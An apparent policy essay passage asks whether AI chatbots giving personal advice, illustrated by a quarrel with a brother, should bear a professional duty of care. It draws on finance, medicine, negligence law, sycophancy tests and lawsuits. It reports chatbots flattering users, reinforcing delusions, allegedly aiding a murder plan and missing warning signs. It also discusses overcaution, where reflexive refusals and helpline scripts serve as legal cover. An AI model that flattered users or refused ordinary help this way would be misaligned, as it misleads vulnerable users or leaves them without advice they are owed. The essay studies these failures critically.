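Some states have reserved certain work for humans. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets only licensed professionals provide therapy and bars companies from offering it to the public through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A 2025 Nevada law forbids AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah's law on mental health chatbots relies more on disclosure, but it also limits advertising and the sale of users' data.

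The question about the brother probably falls outside all three laws. No one needs a licence to give an opinion on a family quarrel, and the Illinois Act exempts self-help material that is not presented as therapy. A company might also avoid such a law by calling its product "support".

Licensing laws fit medical advice better, and plaintiffs have begun to rely on them. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a similar claim about mental health treatment.

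### Knowing the client

Software can ask about a user's circumstances, much as a financial adviser asks about a client's income and goals or a therapist takes a history. In 2017, SEC staff published guidance for automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, which use software to choose and manage portfolios. Registered robo-advisers owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. Because many of their clients never speak to a person, SEC staff focused on the online questionnaire. They told firms to consider whether the questions gather enough information, whether clients can understand them, and whether the software responds when answers contradict each other.

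An assistant could likewise ask whether the brother knew the news was private, whether he had done anything similar before, and whether the user felt safe around him. The question about safety matters most, since advice to make peace could endanger a user whose brother is violent.

The main difficulty is that the assistant hears only one side, and better questions can't change that. A robo-adviser can often check a client's answers against an account balance, but a chatbot can't interview the brother. Therapists have this problem too, though they can watch a client's story change over several months. A one-sided account could mislead an assistant badly. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing, then helped her plan to murder him. The allegations remain unproven,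 and an assistant that doubted every report of abuse would be dangerous too. It is safer to make the advice conditional. Ending contact may be wise if the brother keeps doing this after the user has asked him to stop, and premature if he didn't know the news was private.

An investment adviser knows who the client is and when the relationship began. A chatbot's user may ask one question without logging in, share an account with a partner, or start a new conversation that contains nothing from the last one. The company can fill some of these gaps by storing more personal information, but if a user asks about a quarrel with a brother, it would also be storing information about the brother, who never agreed to that.

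### A reasonable basis and informed consent

Advisers must have grounds for their recommendations and must normally consider alternatives. For the user with the brother, the alternatives include asking the brother for an explanation, telling him less in future, and waiting a month before deciding. An assistant that mentioned none of these would normally fall short of this duty, as would a broker who recommended a fund without looking at any others.

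A company can also check whether a recommendation depends on how the user phrased the request. Turning the user's statement into a question before answering it, as AISI did, could reduce this dependence. AISI also found slightly more sycophancy on hobbies and social relationships than on medical topics and mental health. This suggests that developers may have put their strongest safeguards where the stakes are most obvious, leaving users less protected when they ask about family quarrels.

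The comparison with finance does not extend to judging results. An investigator can calculate what an expensive fund cost a client, but not what the user would have gained by keeping in touch with the brother. Investigators applying a reasonable-basis rule could therefore examine how an assistant reached its advice more easily than whether the advice was right.

Informed consent allows a patient to decide about an operation after the surgeon has explained its risks and alternatives. Similarly, an assistant could tell the user that it has heard only one account, and ask whether they want comfort or an assessment. Terms of service accepted months earlier are a poor substitute, because the user learns nothing from them about the current decision. Consent also doesn't excuse carelessness. Patients who agree to surgery accept its ordinary risks, but they don't permit the surgeon to skip the examination.

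### The professional standard

To decide whether a doctor was negligent, a court needs a standard of ordinary good practice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that under the English *Bolam* test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper and that withstands logical scrutiny. The paper suggests that industry standards could eventually provide this benchmark for AI developers. Such a test would be lenient on sycophancy, because the developers whose opinion counted might all train their systems on the same kind of ratings.

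*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, the "reasonable AI developer", and draws on an old American case about tugboats. The tugs lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios, which could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners carried radios at the time, but the court held that they should have. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew of a cheap and effective remedy for sycophancy but didn't use it could not excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors didn't either.

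Courts sometimes express this reasoning as a formula, which scholars dispute. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. If asking one more question before taking sides prevented one needless estrangement in every 10,000 conversations about family quarrels, and a court valued the loss at £5,000, the expected loss would be 50 pence per conversation, far more than the burden of asking the question. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real probability, and courts have no accepted monetary value for an estrangement.

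Therapists might supply a better standard than developers, but they often disagree. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite an experiment in which Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. Agreement was poor because some prioritised safety, while others prioritised cultural context or keeping the person engaged. Agreement about family quarrels could be lower still. But a legal standard need not identify the best reply. The *Bolam* test allows for differences between competent professionals and excludes only conduct that no responsible group of them would defend. It is hard to imagine a responsible group of counsellors defending a reply that, after three sentences from the user, advised cutting off a brother.

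### Records, supervision and referral

Doctors and financial advisers keep records so that others can later reconstruct what they did. A chatbot company can keep a full transcript, which is more complete than a doctor's notes. But an investigator couldn't tell from the transcript why the model tended to agree, and would also need records of how the company trained it. Lange recommends audit trails that record the basis for decisions affecting users.

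In a clinic, a senior colleague can review a trainee's cases, but no staff could read millions of conversations with an AI assistant. A company would have to use software to pick out worrying ones and have people review a sample. However, the company can correct a fault in one model for all its users at once, whereas a profession has to retrain its members one by one.

The company would still be supervising itself. Lange proposes that reviewers with no commercial tie to the company do the checking, and that they be allowed to see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates and publish what they find. Lange would not consider the duty of care met if a company called monitoring too expensive but never let such reviewers examine the claim.

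Professionals also check the advice they receive. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a doctor who relies on a radiologist, or a lawyer who relies on a forensic accountant, has a duty to "cross-examine" the advice and question obvious errors. A therapist who uses AI can do this, but a person asking it about a brother late at night has no comparable training and may want the answer to be yes.

Referral means sending clients to someone better qualified. An assistant can suggest a counsellor, a mediator or a domestic abuse service, but these suggestions can become disclaimers. OpenAI has defended itself against the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death partly by saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A therapist who had made the same referral that often would have reason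 to conclude it wasn't working and try something else.

### Four rules and one reply

The table applies four possible rules to the agreeable reply, in which the assistant tells the user to cut the brother off.

| Rule | What it demands | Would the agreeable reply comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | A notice that the adviser is an AI | Yes |
| Sycophancy warning | A notice that the system may agree with users who are wrong | Yes |
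| Suitability-type rule | Advice that fits what the user has said about their circumstances and goals | Probably |
| Duty of care | Reasonable questions, attention to alternatives, and grounds for the advice | No |

Neither notice sets any requirements for the reply, but the suitability-type rule would forbid advice that conflicted with known facts. If the user had mentioned that the brother looked after their children every weekday, an assistant that recommended ending contact without discussing childcare would break the rule. But the user has mentioned only grievances, and cutting the brother off is consistent with those, so the rule would allow that advice. A stricter version that required the assistant to gather basic facts first, as brokers must, would come closer to a duty of care.

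In a careful reply, the assistant might say that it must have hurt the user to lose the chance to tell their parents the news themselves. It could add that it has heard only one side, then ask whether the brother knew the news was private and whether the user feels safe with him. If the user wanted an answer immediately, the assistant could suggest telling the brother what he had done wrong and putting off any permanent decision.

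A duty of care doesn't always favour reconciliation. If the user said their brother had threatened them, the assistant should support their wish for distance and help them find protection. If they had been considering the decision for two years and only wanted help wording a message, further questions about the brother's feelings would be intrusive. The duty would require the assistant to respond to these differences rather than follow a single script for every quarrel.

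### Measuring a breach

A regulator could rarely prove carelessness from one reply, because the user may be in the right. Telling a model the same dispute from each side can reveal a pattern of siding with the user. *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 paper by Cheng and several co-authors, reports such a test. In 48 per cent of the disputes, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

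A simple agreement rate can hide this pattern. Suppose two models each judge 1,000 disputes between siblings, hearing every dispute once from each side. In each dispute, one model supports the same sibling whoever is asking. The other decides at random, so it supports both siblings in about 250 disputes, neither in another 250, and the same one in the remaining 500. Both models agree with the person asking half the time, but only the first has a consistent view. Counting the disputes in which a model opposes both siblings would also reveal overcorrection, meaning a habit of needless disagreement. The test is fairest if both versions contain the same facts and only the narrator changes, because two honest siblings would mention different things and a good adviser might sympathise with each of them.

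Regulators could also compare models with people, as Cheng and colleagues did. A large gap between a model's endorsement rate and the human rate would be a useful warning, but matching the human rate would not show that the model judges well. If human judges thought that 400 of 1,000 users were in the right, a model could match their rate by endorsing 400 users at random. It would then wrongly endorse 240 people and wrongly oppose another 240. A limit on total errors would not be enough either, because a model that opposed everyone would make 400 errors instead of 480, yet it would tell every user with an abusive brother that they were wrong to leave. Separate limits on wrong endorsements and wrong opposition would prevent a developer from passing the test with either model.

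The result of a legal test would also depend on who grades the assistant's answers. The readers of a Reddit forum are not a profession, and automated graders can disagree with each other. In AISI's experiments, the choice of grader affected the scores much more than the subject of the conversation did. A legal test would have to fix the grader in advance and check its scores against human judgments.

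Short tests can also miss failures that develop slowly. Peart and colleagues worked with three experienced mental health support workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each contained five warning signs that were worrying together, though none was a crisis alone. The user mentioned the signs either all at once, in the 21st message, or one by one during an ordinary conversation about messages to friends and what to cook. The support workers decided what counted as a good response, which ranged from gently suggesting help to pausing the task. The table gives the share of conversations that met their standard, based on more than 7,400 conversations in total.

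| Models | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

These results measure safeguarding rather than sycophancy, and the user's side of each conversation was scripted. But they bear directly on a duty of care, because the models had all the information they needed and most failed to act on it. The two Claude models did far better, which would make it harder for a competitor to argue that nobody could have done more. Even Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, fell short in 13 per cent of the conversations where the signs were spread out.

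The experiment is also a reason to be wary of developers' own tests. Peart and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported GPT-5 following its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania 93 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but a model clearly can do well when a problem is obvious and badly when it emerges gradually. The user with the brother, for example, might fall out with a friend in March, a colleague in May and the brother in July. An assistant could support each decision sensibly and still help the user become isolated. Only monitoring across conversations would reveal this, and that would further reduce the user's privacy.

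### Laws and lawsuits that go beyond disclosure

Liability gives the other duties force, because a careless adviser may have to pay for the harm. The closest precedent is automated investment advice. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, from which Schwab earned money. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that in most market conditions these cash holdings would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab did not admit or deny the findings. The SEC was therefore able to act on a conflict of interest built into software, although its charges concerned what Schwab had told clients. In 2023 the SEC proposed making firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but it withdrew the proposal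 in June 2025.

State attorneys general have applied existing laws to sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 Other AGs Turn to AI Execs*, the letter describes a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by validating doubts or urging impulsive actions. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports that the letter calls such outputs "dark patterns", a term for manipulative design, and that it reminds companies of their duties to warn users and to keep defective products off the market.

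The letter's demands included safety testing and recall procedures as well as warnings, and companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. The attorneys general also wanted companies to notify users who had received harmful sycophantic outputs, much as they would after a data breach, according to Storyboard18's *State Attorneys General warn AI giants to fix "delusional" chatbot outputs* (2025). The letter created no new duties, and a company could ignore it at the risk of a lawsuit.

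Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 had signed the letter: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a further suit. The eight states rely on consumer protection law and, according to Bernard and Hendrix, treat sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

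The states' main charge, however, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. A company could respond partly by promising less, which would leave its chatbot's advice unchanged. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The article adds that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

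Private plaintiffs have sued over the design itself. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February order that coordinated 12 cases in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by reinforcing delusional beliefs and endorsing suicidal thoughts. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were still pursuing their cases there.

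These suits combine two kinds of claim. In negligence, plaintiffs must prove that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, they need not prove carelessness if they can show that the product was defective, for instance because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes both kinds of claim about the chatbot's design and the lack of warnings. Strict liability traditionally applies to products rather than services, so George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) treats whether a chatbot is a product or a service as an important question. The more a company presents its chatbot as a personal adviser, the more the chatbot may look like a service, and the more natural it becomes to apply a professional's duty of care.

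Courts have not yet settled what a duty of care would require of an AI assistant. In 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, and declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. But Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases, so those cases will not produce a verdict on the standard of care. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

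All these cases involve deaths, violence or severe mental illness. Someone who lost touch with a brother after bad advice would have a much weaker claim, because courts are reluctant to award damages for emotional loss alone and because the user made the final decision. If the law does address ordinary sycophancy, it will probably do so through a regulator that can act on test results without proving that a particular person was harmed.

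### Developers' own codes

Some developers have already written standards that resemble a duty of care. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, tells Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. It also tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't turn it against its users. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also instructs its models not to be sycophantic.

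These codes cover the content of advice, which most disclosure laws do not. A model that followed either code would answer the question about the brother with something close to the careful reply. But the companies write the codes, judge whether their models follow them, and can change them at will. A user who received flattery would have no obvious right to sue for breach of the code.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days, although its Model Spec already warned against sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened its other safeguards. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its other tests and early users' reactions looked good. OpenAI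 did not test specifically for sycophancy before the release, and under a duty of care a regulator could have asked why.

Attorneys general could enforce the codes indirectly. If a company publicly promises that its assistant will not flatter users, but its own tests show the assistant regularly does, a state could treat the promise as deceptive, much as the October suits treat OpenAI's statements about safety. This would give the promises some force, but it would also punish a company with an ambitious code more than one with no code. A law setting a minimum standard for every developer would remove that disadvantage.

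### What a duty of care could cost

Many people ask chatbots for advice because the alternatives are slow or expensive. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37 per cent had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 24 per cent mentioned long waits for other support as a reason, and 66 per cent had found chatbots beneficial, but 11 per cent said they had received harmful information about suicide. People may overrate advice that flatters them, but that does not justify dismissing all the reported benefit. A rule that drove companies to withdraw personal advice would most harm people who have nobody else to ask.

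Companies might keep the service but refuse difficult questions. Doctors sometimes order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a chatbot could likewise answer every mention of a quarrel with a helpline number. If a company can be held liable for bad advice but never for refusing to give any, refusing will look safer. Regulators could reduce this incentive by counting needless refusals as failures. The support workers in the study by Peart and colleagues similarly decided that in some scenarios the assistant should finish the user's task while gently suggesting help.

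Compliance costs would also favour large companies. If testing and outside review cost £2 million a year, a company with 100 million users would pay 2 pence per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay £100 per user. ChatGPT already has nearly half the American market, according to the states suing OpenAI, and an expensive duty could entrench its lead. Publicly funded tests that any developer could run would lower the cost for small firms.

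Exempting small firms would be riskier, because an app with 20,000 users may be a companion that remembers every quarrel and encourages people to confide in it. Varying the duty with the kind of advice a product is designed to encourage would make more sense. A recipe assistant whose users occasionally mention a quarrel with a brother might only need to stay neutral and suggest someone to talk to, while a companion app designed for people to confide in every day would also have to monitor how its advice affected them over time.
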